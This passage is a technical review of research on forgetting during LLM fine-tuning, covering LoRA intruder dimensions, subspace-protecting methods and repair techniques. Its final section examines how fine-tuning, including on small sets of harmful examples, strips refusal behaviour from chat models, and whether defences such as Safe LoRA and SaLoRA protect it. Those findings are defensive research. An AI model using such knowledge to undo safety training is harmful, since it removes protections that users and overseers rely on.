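*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) compared the leading singular directions of weight matrices before and after fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning mostly made small adjustments to the existing directions, while LoRA often introduced strong new ones unlike any of the originals, called intruder dimensions. A leading singular vector of the tuned matrix counts as an intruder if its cosine similarity with every singular vector of the original matrix is below a threshold, such as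 0.5. This can happen even if the original vectors span the whole space, since a vector spread evenly over 4,096 of them has a cosine similarity of only 1/64 with each.

Among RoBERTa-base models trained with different learning rates, those with more intruders had forgotten more of what they learned in pretraining. The rank correlation was 0.97, compared with 0.59 in LLaMA2-7B. To test whether intruders cause the forgetting, Shuttleworth and colleagues weakened the top intruder in each matrix after training. In a LLaMA2-7B model fine-tuned on mathematics, reducing these intruders to 30% of their strength reduced forgetting by a third and lowered test accuracy by only 0.1%.

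Weakening original singular directions of similar strength made forgetting worse. This is a weak control because those directions come from pretraining, so damaging them would probably hurt old skills anyway. Weakening a different part of the LoRA update by the same amount would be more informative.

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, provide a better control by giving different layers updates of equal size. They use the singular values of each layer's original matrix to calculate how strong the leading component of a LoRA update must be before an intruder appears. Layers above their thresholds caused up to 240 times as much forgetting as layers below. Full fine-tuning spreads its update over many directions, so no single component gets strong enough to cross the threshold.

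Across 18 adapters, the formula predicted the measured threshold to within a factor of two for 82% of layers. Using each adapter's median measured threshold for all its layers does about as well, but the formula doesn't require measuring any thresholds. Given one layer with an intruder and one without, the formula also identifies the one with the intruder 89% of the time on average.

The damage can grow quickly past the threshold. For one mathematics adapter on Llama-3.1-8B, doubling the strength of the update raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 7.2 to 13.7, and a second doubling raised it to more than 15,000.

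Intruders can't explain all forgetting, since full fine-tuning produces almost no intruders yet usually forgets more than LoRA after a single task. But when Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in a row, merging each adapter into the weights before starting the next task, each task added its own intruders and LoRA lost the earlier tasks faster than full fine-tuning did. LoRA forgot the most at the lowest ranks, which is the opposite of the rank effect in Marchetta and colleagues' model. Intruders, like principal weight directions, depend only on the weights, so they need not be sharp directions.

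### When a shared direction helps

The damage estimate assumed that the old task had nothing left to learn. Suppose instead that, along one direction with curvature λ, the old task's minimum is still a distance r ahead. Moving a distance c along this direction changes the old loss by

½λ(c − r)² − ½λr² = ½λc(c − 2r)

If r is zero, any movement raises the old loss. If r is positive, moving forward keeps the old loss below its starting value until c reaches 2r. Beyond that point, the weights have overshot so far that the old loss is higher than it was at the start. Moving backward always raises the old loss. High curvature makes both the benefit and the damage larger.

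Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems may often be a case where r is positive. In *Beyond Forgetting*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used RLVR to train Qwen3-4B on ten kinds of algorithmic puzzle in turn and, in a separate run, on six kinds of algebra problem. They also trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on three sequences of visual puzzles. Across the five sequences, later training lowered accuracy on earlier tasks by an average of only 2.5 percentage points. In the algorithmic sequence, it raised accuracy on earlier tasks by 1.6 points.

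The gradients of the ten algorithmic tasks had an average pairwise cosine of 0.345, and 82% of the pairs had a positive cosine. For a small enough step along one task's gradient, the effect on another task is proportional to the inner product of the two gradients, so a positive cosine means that training on one task should help the other. The tasks also had plenty of room to improve, since average accuracy was only 49.9% at the end of the sequence.

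Luo and colleagues attribute the modest forgetting to "shared reasoning", but the tasks could share something simpler, such as the need to stop and answer. In one puzzle about measuring water with jugs, the untrained model found the best solution, then kept rechecking it until its output ended without an answer. After training on that task, it gave a valid answer, and by the end of the sequence it did so with about half as much reasoning text. Learning to stop and answer would help with every task and also make the gradients align.

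The visual puzzles fit the explanation less well. Every pair of visual tasks had a positive cosine, yet the three visual sequences lost 7.2, 1.5 and 4.2 points, more than either text sequence. Luo and colleagues measured these gradients in runs that mixed in prompts from earlier tasks, and in one of those runs accuracy on earlier tasks fell by 18 points. Some of this may be noise, because the visual test sets had only about 150 to 280 questions each, and final accuracy in the ordinary runs was 25% to 35% on four-option questions. But the forgetting could also be real, since positive cosines describe only the start of a step and can't rule out overshooting.

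Gradients from the algorithmic and algebra tasks were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine of −0.01. No training sequence included both kinds of task, so the study doesn't show whether training on one would preserve skill at the other. Because the study used only reinforcement learning, it also can't separate the effect of the training method from that of choosing related tasks.

RLVR updates are small, which could be part of the reason the forgetting is modest. In the formula, the benefit is proportional to c and the damage to c². An update one tenth as large keeps a tenth of the benefit but does a hundredth of the damage. So if a small update is enough to learn the new task, it is more likely than a larger one to help the old task.

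The same update can also help one old skill and harm another that depends on the same direction. With λ = 100 and c = 0.1, the loss rises by 0.5 for a skill already at its minimum and falls by 0.5 for a skill whose minimum is 0.1 ahead.

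## Fine-tuning methods that protect chosen directions

Protecting chosen directions during fine-tuning is one way to test whether a model's general abilities sit there. The basic tool is gradient projection, which subtracts the protected part of the gradient before each step:

g' = g − UUᵀg

The columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span the protected subspace. With two weights and the first axis protected, U has the single column (1, 0). If the gradient is (3, 4), its protected part is (3, 0). Subtracting that part leaves (0, 4), so training changes only the second weight.

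After each task, Saha, Garg and Roy's Gradient Projection Memory (2021) runs an SVD on the activations and adds the leading directions to the protected set. If an old input a lies entirely within that set, every later change ΔW to the layer satisfies ΔWa = 0, so the layer's output for that input cannot change. This guarantee holds wherever the network stores its skills, but the method needs data from every old task. No small dataset can represent everything a language model learned in pretraining. O-LoRA (2023) discourages overlap between the adapters for different tasks, which can protect earlier fine-tuning, but it does not identify any directions in the pretrained weights to protect.

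Newer methods protect the principal weight directions, which can be found without old data. Nayak, Killamsetty and colleagues (2026), in *Sculpting Subspaces*, justify this choice with an earlier finding that a model's largest Hessian eigenvalues correlate with the largest singular values of its weight matrices. But these methods don't guarantee that outputs on old inputs stay the same, because old inputs can also have components along the weak directions. They measured these components for one matrix in Granite 8B, a model with eight billion weights. Old inputs had an average component of 55.5 along the strongest direction, 18.1 along the second and 1.8 along the third, with smaller components after that. However, the matrix has about 4,000 directions, and 4,000 components of 0.3 each would have a combined length of about 19, roughly as large as the component along the second direction.

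### Three ways to protect a matrix

The three methods below differ in how much of a matrix they restrict. Written in terms of the singular directions of W, any change to W has four parts:

- a connects protected inputs to protected outputs
- b connects free inputs to protected outputs
- c connects protected inputs to free outputs
- d connects free inputs to free outputs

For diag(3, 1) with the first direction protected, these are the four entries of the change. Blocking a alone does not keep the leading direction fixed. For example, adding 0.5 to c, the bottom-left entry, turns the leading output pattern by about 11 degrees.

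| Method | Rule | Share of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Subspace Tuning, 99% of directions protected | Forbids a, b and c | 99.99% |
| Orthogonal Subspace Fine-Tuning, 80% protected | Forbids a | 64% |
| Rotation-Preserving SFT, 768 directions protected | Penalizes a | 3.5% |

### Two controls

Any of these methods could preserve old abilities for reasons unrelated to the directions it protects. In the two-weight example from the previous section, ordinary training raised the old task's loss by 12.625, while protecting x and changing only y raised it by 0.5. Protecting y instead would raise it by 50, so the choice of direction matters a great deal in this example. Stopping ordinary training early, at x = y = 0.1, also limits the rise to about 0.5 without protecting either weight, but it leaves 64% of the new task's loss.

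Testing whether the protected directions hold the model's abilities requires two controls. One protects an equal number of random directions, and the other compares updates of equal size. Both should compare models that have learned the new task equally well. None of the papers that introduce the three methods reports either control, so their results can show that restricting the update helps, but not that the protected directions hold those abilities.

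### Subspace Tuning

*Towards Continual Learning* (Chavan, Sareen and colleagues, 2026) introduced Subspace Tuning, which has the strictest rule. It normally protects 99% of each matrix's singular directions, counted by number, not energy. In a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, this leaves 41 weak directions on each side, so an update has 41 × 41 = 1,681 free numbers instead of 16.8 million. Rectangular matrices have more because their longer side has extra directions, so a 4,096 by 12,288 matrix has about 338,000. Across Qwen3-8B, the total is roughly 39 million, which is plenty for learning a task.

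The method projects the optimizer's final step rather than the gradient, because Adam can undo a projection of the gradient. Suppose the protected direction is (2, 1) and the projected gradient is (−1, 2), which is perpendicular to it. Adam's first step changes both weights by the same amount, along (−1, 1), so 10% of the step's squared length lies in the protected direction.

Chavan and colleagues tested where to apply the projection by training versions of a model with half a billion weights on eight short sentence completions, such as one about the capital of France. All the versions learned them almost perfectly.

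| What they projected | Share of the change in protected parts | Rise in loss on unrelated sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98% | 13.0 |
| The gradient | 69% | 0.72 |
| The gradient and the step | 0% | 3.28 |
| The step | 0% | 0.13 |

The last two versions stayed in the same subspace, but one did 25 times as much damage as the other. Because Adam scales its steps by the recent size of the gradient, projecting the gradient first makes the steps in the free directions larger. The version that projected both also did more damage than the version with 69% of its change in protected parts. This is a tiny experiment, but it shows that avoiding the protected directions is not enough if the weights move too far in the others.

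In the main experiments, the method preserved old abilities very well. The table shows results for Qwen3 models after five passes through a set of worked science solutions. The score for old abilities is the average of five tests covering science, general knowledge, mathematics, coding and instruction following.

| Model size | New task, untrained | New task, SFT | New task, Subspace Tuning | Old abilities, SFT | Old abilities, Subspace Tuning |
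|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 54.1% | 69.5% | 67.1% | −30.4 | −8.0 |
| 4B | 67.9% | 73.4% | 80.4% | −36.5 | −3.6 |
| 8B | 60.2% | 76.1% | 85.4% | −33.9 | −0.9 |
| 14B | 69.4% | 78.0% | 86.5% | −37.7 | −0.9 |

The three larger models learned the new task better with the restriction than without it, so Subspace Tuning did not simply prevent learning.

However, science was the most favorable of the four subjects. When Chavan and colleagues trained the 8B model on pathology and medicine, the strict version left it 1.0 and 2.4 points worse at the new task than before training, so its good retention means little. A looser version recomputes the singular directions every ten steps, which can free previously protected directions. It gained 3.8 and 1.8 points on the same subjects but lost 8.7 and 9.8 points of old ability. In pathology, the best compromise combined the strict version with self-distillation,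 in which the model trains on its own rewrites of the examples. This combination gained 3.7 points on the new task and lost 0.8 points of old ability.

The strict version is close to the shielding test proposed at the start, which moves the weights only in unprotected directions and measures which abilities survive. On Qwen3-8B, nearly all survived. But when Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct learned to use software tools, its score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, fell from 80.5% to 65.5%, compared with 74.3% after ordinary SFT. Its instruction-following score fell only from 71.5% to 70.4% with Subspace Tuning, but to 45.7% with SFT. So the ability that HellaSwag measures can decline even when the strongest 99% of directions stay fixed. The damage came either from changes in the weakest directions or from changes to the embeddings and normalization weights, which the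 method does not restrict.

The missing control for update size matters because both methods used the same learning rate. If Adam's step were spread evenly over all directions, the projection would keep only about 1% of the step's length in the square matrix above and 8% in the rectangular one. Second-order damage grows with the square of the distance moved, so steps this small would do little harm in almost any direction.

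The shared learning rate, 0.00005, may also have been too high for SFT. After SFT on the medical examples, the 8B model solved none of the problems on HumanEval, a coding test, compared with 91.5% before. In a sweep on financial questions, SFT scored highest on the new task at the lowest rate tried, 0.00001. Chavan and colleagues acknowledge that they have not compared the methods with fully tuned learning rates. They did try one alternative restraint, a penalty for moving the model's output probabilities away from the original model's. It protected old abilities poorly on the financial questions, where scores on those abilities were 23% or lower at every penalty strength.

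Results from OPLoRA, a related adapter method, count against the idea that general ability sits in a few leading directions. With its original settings, OPLoRA protects 16 to 128 directions per matrix and lost an average of 17.9 points of old ability across the four subjects. When Chavan and colleagues raised the protected share to 99%, the loss fell to 8.0 points, with almost the same accuracy on the new tasks. If the top 128 directions held the model's general abilities, the extra protection should have made little difference.

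A good random control would confine each update to a random set of 41 directions on each side of a square matrix. This update would have only about 1% of its energy in the 41 strongest output directions, so it would mostly avoid them. If it learned as much and preserved old abilities as well as the SVD-based method, the SVD would be unnecessary.

### Orthogonal Subspace Fine-Tuning

Nayak and colleagues designed Orthogonal Subspace Fine-Tuning (OSFT) for learning many tasks in sequence. Before each task, OSFT takes the SVD of every matrix and protects a fraction 0.1 + 0.7I of its directions, where I is the layer's importance, measured by how similar its outputs are to its inputs and scaled to average 1 across layers. A layer of average importance therefore keeps 80% of its directions, and layers that pass their inputs on nearly unchanged keep more.

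Their formula removes only part a of the gradient, but the implementation they describe is stricter. It freezes the strong pieces of the matrix and trains the weak ones while keeping them perpendicular to the strong ones. This would leave only part d free if Adam did not interfere.

They tested OSFT on TRACE, a sequence of eight tasks that includes coding, mathematics and several languages, using the seven-billion-weight LLaMA-2 chat model.

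| Method | Final average accuracy | Average change on earlier tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 23.0% | −8.3 |
| O-LoRA | 41.3% | −6.2 |
| OSFT | 48.4% | −7.1 |
| Training on all tasks together | 52.3% | – |

OSFT had the highest final accuracy of the sequential methods, but it forgot slightly more than O-LoRA did. Its advantage comes from learning each task better initially. Judging from the figures, average accuracy immediately after training was about 55% for OSFT, 47% for O-LoRA and 30% for ordinary fine-tuning.

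General abilities changed unevenly. The score on MMLU, a broad exam, rose from 46.6% to 47.7%, while accuracy on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, fell from 26.1% to 7.7%. Merullo and colleagues' deletions also damaged arithmetic while sparing some other abilities, so arithmetic may depend on directions that OSFT doesn't protect. Nayak and colleagues instead attribute the drop to the new tasks, which lacked examples of worked reasoning. If so, the model may still be able to do arithmetic but have stopped writing out its steps.

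Their ablations vary how much the method protects. On a five-task benchmark, the default settings gave 79.6% accuracy. Protecting half of the directions in every layer gave 55.8%, protecting nearly everything gave 48.0%, and training the weak pieces without the projection gave 31.2%. The last result shows that the projection helps, but projecting away from random directions might help too. In their theory, the compared methods all make updates of the same size, which they call "purely a theoretical device", and the experiments don't match the sizes.

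### Rotation-Preserving SFT

A gentler approach allows the leading directions to change but makes the change costly. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), a paper from May, adds a penalty to the loss for each matrix:

λ‖Uᵀ(W − W₀)V‖²

W₀ is the original matrix, and U and V contain its strongest output and input patterns, usually 768 of each. With λ = 1, U = V = (1, 0)ᵀ and W₀ = diag(3, 1), changing the 3 to 3.5 adds a penalty of 0.25, while changing any other entry adds none.

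The paper supports this choice of directions with a measurement on the first attention layer of three models. About 5% of the possible changes to one matrix, those linking its strongest inputs and outputs, held about 20% of the gradient energy, which the paper uses as a substitute for curvature. This is four times the share expected by chance, so principal weight directions overlap with sensitive ones, but about 80% of the sensitivity lies elsewhere. If training moved the weights equally in every direction, freezing this block would prevent about 20% of the second-order damage in that matrix, compared with about 5% for a random block of the same size.

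The table shows how the number of protected directions affected two models trained on mathematics. Each general score is an average over six tests of knowledge, reasoning, instruction following and safety.

| Directions protected | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | Qwen2.5-7B, general | Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | Llama-3.1-8B, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 36.5% | 55.3% | 17.6% | 40.6% |
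| None (SFT) | 37.8% | 51.1% | 25.7% | 41.6% |
| 256 | 38.6% | 52.9% | 26.0% | 44.2% |
| 768 | 39.2% | 53.2% | 26.0% | 45.2% |
| 2,048 | 38.4% | 54.6% | 24.0% | 43.0% |
| All | 37.1% | 55.2% | 18.2% | 41.1% |

The method in the last row penalizes changes in all directions equally. It is the closest the paper has to a control, and it preserved general ability best on Qwen. But it also prevented much of the learning, so protecting 768 directions was still a better compromise. On Llama, SFT didn't lower the general score, so there was no average loss to prevent.

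These general scores come from a single answer per question, and the benefit looks smaller in the paper's evaluation with four answers. In that evaluation, Llama scored 43.3% after SFT and 43.4% with the penalty. Qwen2.5-7B fell from 54.1% to 52.7% after SFT and to 53.4% with the penalty. For a Qwen model with three billion weights, the penalty reduced the drop from 6.2 points to 4.6. A modest restriction on any 5% of the possible changes might have a similar effect, so the random control would be especially useful here.

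The results also suggest that a high learning rate may have contributed to the damage in Subspace Tuning's baseline. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* used a learning rate of 0.000001, a fiftieth of the rate in Chavan and colleagues' main experiments, and Qwen2.5-7B lost only 1.4 points after ordinary SFT with 12 passes through 25,000 mathematics examples. However, the two papers also used different models, data and tests.

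### Comparing methods at equal parameter budgets

*PEFT-Arena* (Huang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compares many fine-tuning methods on the same data. It includes none of the three methods above, but several of its LoRA variants treat the leading directions differently. The table shows changes in percentage points after SFT of Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics. Each method trained about 20 million parameters.

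| Method | Treatment of leading directions | Mathematics | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | None | +7.2 | −7.8 |
| PiSSA | Starts the adapter from the strongest | +9.2 | −22.2 |
| MiLoRA | Starts the adapter from the weakest | +7.3 | −9.4 |
| KeepLoRA | Keeps updates away from the strongest | +5.2 | −3.2 |
| OFT | Rotates the matrix | +11.6 | −2.6 |

PiSSA's mathematics score on a Llama model fell from about 28% to under 1%, which suggests that training broke down, so its large loss is weak evidence that changing the leading directions is harmful. MiLoRA, which starts from the weakest directions, offers a cleaner comparison with LoRA and showed no advantage over it. This may be because MiLoRA's updates can move to other directions during training. KeepLoRA, which restricts the whole update, forgot less than LoRA but also learned less.

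Orthogonal fine-tuning (OFT) had the best balance of learning and retention in the table, which is the hardest result to reconcile with the case for protecting leading directions. OFT multiplies each weight matrix by a rotation, which preserves every singular value but can turn the leading directions. For example, rotating the outputs of diag(3, 1) by 10 degrees leaves the singular values at 3 and 1 but turns both output directions by 10 degrees. Rotation-Preserving SFT tries to limit such rotations. Zeju Qiu and Weiyang Liu helped develop both OFT and the benchmark, so this is not an independent test of OFT. The comparison among the LoRA variants doesn't have this problem.

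Methods with equal parameter budgets can still change the weights by different amounts. Huang and colleagues also moved fine-tuned models part of the way back towards their starting weights and found that SFT had often gone past the point that best balanced new and old abilities. A method could therefore do well in the comparison just by changing the weights less. The type of training also mattered. When they used reinforcement learning on all of Qwen's weights, with no protected directions, its mathematics score rose by 12.3 points and its general score by 1.7.

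### Can a model recover forgotten abilities?

A model can score poorly after fine-tuning even though its weights still hold the ability. Chavan and colleagues tried a repair method called ReInvoke, which pulls a fine-tuned model's outputs back towards the original model's. It raised the medical model's HumanEval score from 0% to 86.6%, close to the original 91.5%. The model probably still had most of its coding ability but had stopped producing code in a usable form. ReInvoke did not help the model trained on financial questions, whose average across old abilities stayed at 22.5%, compared with 81.0% originally.

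Every experiment in this section is harder to interpret because a method can protect a test score by preserving the model's answer format, and the directions responsible for the format may not be the ones that store the ability.

*HyperRepair* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recovers abilities without changing the fine-tuned weights. A small side network takes the model's internal activations as input and adds a correction to them just before the output layer. A gate between 0 and 1 sets the strength of the correction for each prompt. It should be near 1 for general questions and near 0 for questions from the model's specialist field, where the uncorrected answer is better.

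A second network generates the side network for each new model from a record of how fine-tuning changed the model's activations on 150 general prompts. After training on models fine-tuned in nine fields, it can repair models from three other fields without examples from those fields or further training. In the main test on six such models, the repaired models averaged 93.4% of the base models' general score and 99.5% of the fine-tuned models' score in their own fields.

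The side network adds only about 0.13% to the size of the model, so the frozen weights must still perform most of the computation. But Tang and colleagues trained the original repairs on labeled examples of general tasks, so some of the improvement could be new learning. One could check by training the same kind of side network for the base model, which has forgotten nothing. If its general score rose by a similar amount, the repair would mostly be new learning. If the score barely rose, the fine-tuned models probably still had the abilities and needed only a small correction to use them.

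## Whether safety behaviour has weight directions of its own

Fine-tuning can make a chat model less likely to refuse harmful requests, even when none of the training examples is harmful. In *SaLoRA*, Li, Si and colleagues (2025) used rank-16 LoRA to fine-tune Llama-2-chat-7B on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers. The share of test requests that got harmful answers rose from zero to 23.7%. If refusals depend on a few weight directions of their own, shielding those directions could prevent this.

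Many developers publish both a base model and an aligned version, trained further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Subtracting the base weights from the aligned weights gives the alignment update. *LoX* (2025) hypothesises that the top singular directions of this update span a safety subspace, and that later fine-tuning makes a model less safe by counteracting the update along those directions.

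However, the alignment update changes much more than safety. *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) reports that the aligned version of Qwen2.5-1.5B solved 47% of GSM8K maths problems, compared with 21% for the base version. The update's leading directions could therefore serve arithmetic or instruction following as much as refusal.

### Safe LoRA

Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, repair a LoRA adapter after training, without using any data. For each adapted matrix, the method works as follows:

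1. Compute the alignment update V, the aligned weights minus the base weights.
2. Multiply the adapter's update ΔW by C = VVᵀ/‖V‖, which favours the output patterns that alignment changed most.
3. Measure the cosine similarity between ΔW and CΔW.
4. If the similarity is below a threshold, replace ΔW with CΔW. Otherwise, leave it alone.

In one test, Hsu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples. GPT-4 graded the model's harmfulness from 1 (safest) to 5. The score rose from 1.058 to 4.66, and Safe LoRA brought it back to 1.055. A more demanding test mixed the harmful examples with 1,000 dialogue summaries. Ordinary LoRA raised the summary score from 34% to 50.7% and harmfulness to 2.63. Safe LoRA cut harmfulness to 1.30 and kept the summary score at 49.8% by changing the updates in only seven layers, about 11% of the total.

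These results may be due more to the size of the update than to its direction, because C is not a true projection. If V is diag(3, 1), C is about diag(2.85, 0.32), which enlarges one part of the update and shrinks the other. If V is ten times smaller, so is C, and both parts shrink. In general, C can't multiply any part of an update by more than V's largest singular value, so if alignment changed a matrix only slightly, Safe LoRA nearly erases the adapter's update to it.

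Erasing the update would explain the first test, in which the repaired model scored almost exactly the same as the original on harmfulness and general quality. In the second test, the other layers could have kept the summarizing skill. Deleting the updates in the same seven layers, or shrinking them equally in all directions, would show whether the alignment directions matter, but the main comparisons include neither control.

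Hsu and colleagues also tried the exact projection, V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ, and got a harmfulness score of 1.18 in the first test. When V is square and the inverse exists, this formula gives the identity matrix, so it should have left the update unchanged. The measured effect must depend on how the software handled the inverse.

Safe LoRA also needs a suitable aligned model. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) reports poor results when V came from Mistral-7B-Instruct, and used Zephyr-7B, another aligned model, instead. A later defence, *CSULoRA* (2026), gradually shrinks the parts of an update outside the alignment subspace instead of removing them, but still treats the leading alignment directions as "practical proxies" for the directions that matter.

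### SaLoRA

SaLoRA instead finds its subspace by running about 300 harmful requests with safe replies through the original model, recording each layer's outputs and taking their 32 strongest patterns. During training, it removes the part of the adapter's output that lies along these patterns, so the adapter can't change a layer's output along them for any input.

Safe LoRA keeps an update inside one subspace, while SaLoRA keeps it out of another. The methods don't contradict each other, because the first subspace is based on what alignment changed and the second on what the aligned model computes. The table shows the share of harmful answers after training on Alpaca with rank-16 adapters.

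| Model | Before training | LoRA | Safe LoRA | SaLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-chat-7B | 0.0% | 23.7% | 15.7% | 3.5% |
| Llama-2-chat-13B | 0.0% | 15.7% | 10.1% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.4% | 11.7% | 8.5% | 2.9% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 47.8% | 82.5% | 63.0% | 31.7% |

SaLoRA did best on every model, and on Llama-2-chat-7B it also matched or beat ordinary LoRA on commonsense questions. But preserving a model's old behaviour can't explain why Mistral became safer than it was before training. The SaLoRA paper suggests that training may have weakened competing features.

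It is also unclear how specific the 32 patterns are to safety. The strongest patterns in a layer's outputs may be much the same on harmful requests as on any other text, in which case SaLoRA protects the model's general way of processing language. Repeating the experiment with 300 harmless requests, or with random patterns, would test this, but the main results include neither comparison.

### Testing the alignment directions

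Ponkshe and colleagues tested the hypothesis behind these defences on five models: Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 2 7B, and Qwen2.5 1.5B, 3B and 7B. They took the SVD of each matrix's alignment update and kept the k strongest output directions, which span the alignment subspace. They then fine-tuned the aligned models and split each new update into a parallel part inside this subspace and an orthogonal part outside it. To see what each part does, they added it alone to the aligned model. As controls, they repeated the procedure with k random singular directions from the same alignment update, and with the top k directions of a random matrix.

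The first experiment trained one copy of each model on 20,000 mathematics problems and another on 4,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs. The alignment subspace held no more of either update's energy than a random subspace of the same size, but the part of the update inside it had a stronger effect than an equally large random part. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, full fine-tuning on mathematics raised GSM8K accuracy from 47% to 61%. Applying only the part of that update in the quarter of directions that alignment changed most gave 53%, compared with 50% for a random quarter. Harmful training raised harmfulness from 1.55 to 2.09 on a scale of 1 to 5. The quarter that alignment changed most gave 1.80, and a random quarter gave 1.66.

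The next table shows such results as shares of the full change, calculated from the published scores. "Random" means singular directions picked at random from the alignment update.

| Model | Mathematics gain, top quarter | Mathematics gain, random quarter | Harmfulness rise, top quarter | Harmfulness rise, random quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 35% | 13% | 39% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 43% | 21% | 46% | 20% |
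| Qwen2.5-3B | 27% | 18% | 35% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 14% | 32% | 17% |
| Llama 2 7B | 40% | 30% | 36% | 10% |

In all five models, a harmful update did more damage when confined to the alignment subspace than when confined to random directions. This counts against Safe LoRA's rationale, because the update should have done less damage if that subspace were safe. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the leading alignment directions are simply those along which a model's behaviour changes easily, for better or worse.

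The two smallest models fit that conclusion well. In the 7B models, the top directions had a clear advantage for harmfulness but little or none for mathematics, so they may matter somewhat more for safety than for mathematics. The mathematics figures are too coarse to settle this, because full training raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by only seven points, so a one-point difference is 14% of the gain.

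### Removing harm from a mixed update

A defender usually faces a mixture of useful and harmful training data. Ponkshe and colleagues trained the models on 80% mathematics and 20% harmful examples, then removed the leading alignment directions from the update. Usefulness and harmfulness fell together. Removing these directions lowered mathematics accuracy more than removing random directions did, and it reduced harmfulness no faster.

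The text describes removing the directions in this experiment, but the table captions say the results are for the parallel part. The scores rise as the subspace grows, which fits the captions better. The tables can still be used to compare alignment directions with random ones. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the choice hardly changed the trade-off between mathematics performance and harmfulness. The full mixed update gave 60% in mathematics and a harmfulness of 2.16, while keeping the top quarter of directions gave 53% and 1.65, and keeping a random quarter gave 52% and 1.62.

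One result from Ponkshe and colleagues suggests caution about small differences in harmfulness scores. When they kept 99% of the directions, harmfulness fell from 2.16 to 1.92, whether they chose the directions by strength or at random. Discarding 1% of the directions at random shouldn't undo almost 40% of the rise, so something else in the procedure or the grading must affect the score.

### Which updates overlap

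Perhaps the safety subspace exists but isn't among the leading alignment directions. To look for it elsewhere, Ponkshe and colleagues compared the mathematics, harmful and alignment updates in pairs. For each update, they kept just enough of the strongest output directions to hold a set share of its energy. Their overlap score, like Hu and colleagues', is the average squared cosine of the principal angles. Two random subspaces would score, on average, the dimension of the larger one divided by that of the whole space, or about 1% for subspaces of 10 and 40 dimensions among 4,096.

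All the pairs of updates overlapped more than they would by chance. Harmful training undoes alignment, so if both acted on a safety subspace, the harmful and alignment updates should overlap most. But in every layer of every model, some other pair overlapped more. When the overlaps were averaged, the useful and harmful updates usually overlapped most.

This comparison is biased because the useful and harmful updates both came from short runs that started from the same aligned model and used the same settings, while the alignment update came from the developers' much longer training of the base model. As with the fine-tunes in Kaushik and colleagues' collections, the useful and harmful updates could overlap because of their shared setup, without sharing any skill. Comparing two harmful runs on different data, and two useful ones, would show how much overlap to expect from the setup alone.

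The score also leaves out the inputs. Suppose one update connects the first input to the first output, and another connects the second input to the first output. Their output directions are identical, so the overlap is 1, even though the updates respond to different inputs. A mechanism that responds only to harmful requests might differ from others mainly in its inputs. The projections have the same limitation, as do Safe LoRA and SaLoRA, which also act on the output side.

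### How far the negative result reaches

Ponkshe and colleagues ruled out several simpler explanations. In the two Qwen models they checked, the projections left MMLU scores almost unchanged, so a general loss of ability doesn't explain the changes in harmfulness. Refusals of harmless requests also stayed low, at 3% to 6%. The results held for a Llama model that they aligned using a different method. None of the individual layers they tried in Qwen2.5-1.5B separated safety from learning.

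They also tried to isolate safety by training base models only on safe answers, with less success. This training lowered Llama 2 7B's harmfulness score only from 4.27 to 3.54, while the official chat model scored 1.74. Because the training added so little safety, its weight update is poorly suited to finding a safety subspace.

The narrow range of harmfulness scores limits how large a selective effect could appear. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the scores range only from about 1.5 to 2.2 on the five-point scale. The range is wider for Llama 2 7B, from 1.74 to 3.41, and the alignment directions also looked most relevant to harm in that model. None of the models has more than seven billion weights.

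Ponkshe and colleagues applied every projection after training, when the model could no longer adapt. A model trained with the projections in place from the start might learn the useful task another way. They also took their subspaces from differences between weights, so they did not test the output patterns that SaLoRA protects. Their experiments are strong evidence that the leading alignment directions aren't reserved for safety, but much weaker evidence that no set of weights is reserved for it.

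### A small set of scattered weights

Earlier studies had linked refusals to a single direction in a model's activations and safety to a small share of its weights. In contrast to Ponkshe and colleagues' result, *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) found that safety training with LoRA produces updates nearly perpendicular to the principal weight directions. The largest cosine between them was usually below 0.1, compared with more than 0.4 for full fine-tuning. But these updates may not be specific to safety. Shuttleworth and colleagues found that LoRA often introduces directions unlike the original ones, called intruder dimensions, when it learns other tasks too.

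Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) present the strongest contrary evidence in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*. They looked for individual weights instead of directions. Multiplying a weight by its gradient estimates how much the loss on a given answer would change if the weight were set to zero. They deleted the weights that, by this estimate, contributed most to harmful answers, except those also important for ordinary instructions.

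Deleting 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, or roughly 70,000 to 140,000 in a model with 14 billion, greatly reduced harmful answers, even when the model had lost its ability to refuse. Scores on knowledge, mathematics and coding stayed largely intact. Deleting the next-ranked weights, or random weights of similar size, did not have this effect on harmful answers. Deleting weights found using one type of harm, such as malware, also reduced others, such as hate speech.

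The method excludes weights that ordinary tasks need, so it should be somewhat selective. But excluding those weights doesn't guarantee selectivity, because when Orgad and colleagues applied the method to factual knowledge, they couldn't remove the target ability cleanly. Selectivity was also much weaker in models without alignment training. Across a series of OLMo 3 7B checkpoints, it became robust only after the model had trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

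This can be true even if there is no safety subspace of the kind Ponkshe and colleagues tested. Suppose a behaviour depends only on the two diagonal weights of a two-by-two matrix. Between them, those weights affect both outputs, so the only output subspace that contains their effects is the whole plane. A small set of weights scattered across a large matrix can likewise affect most of its output directions.

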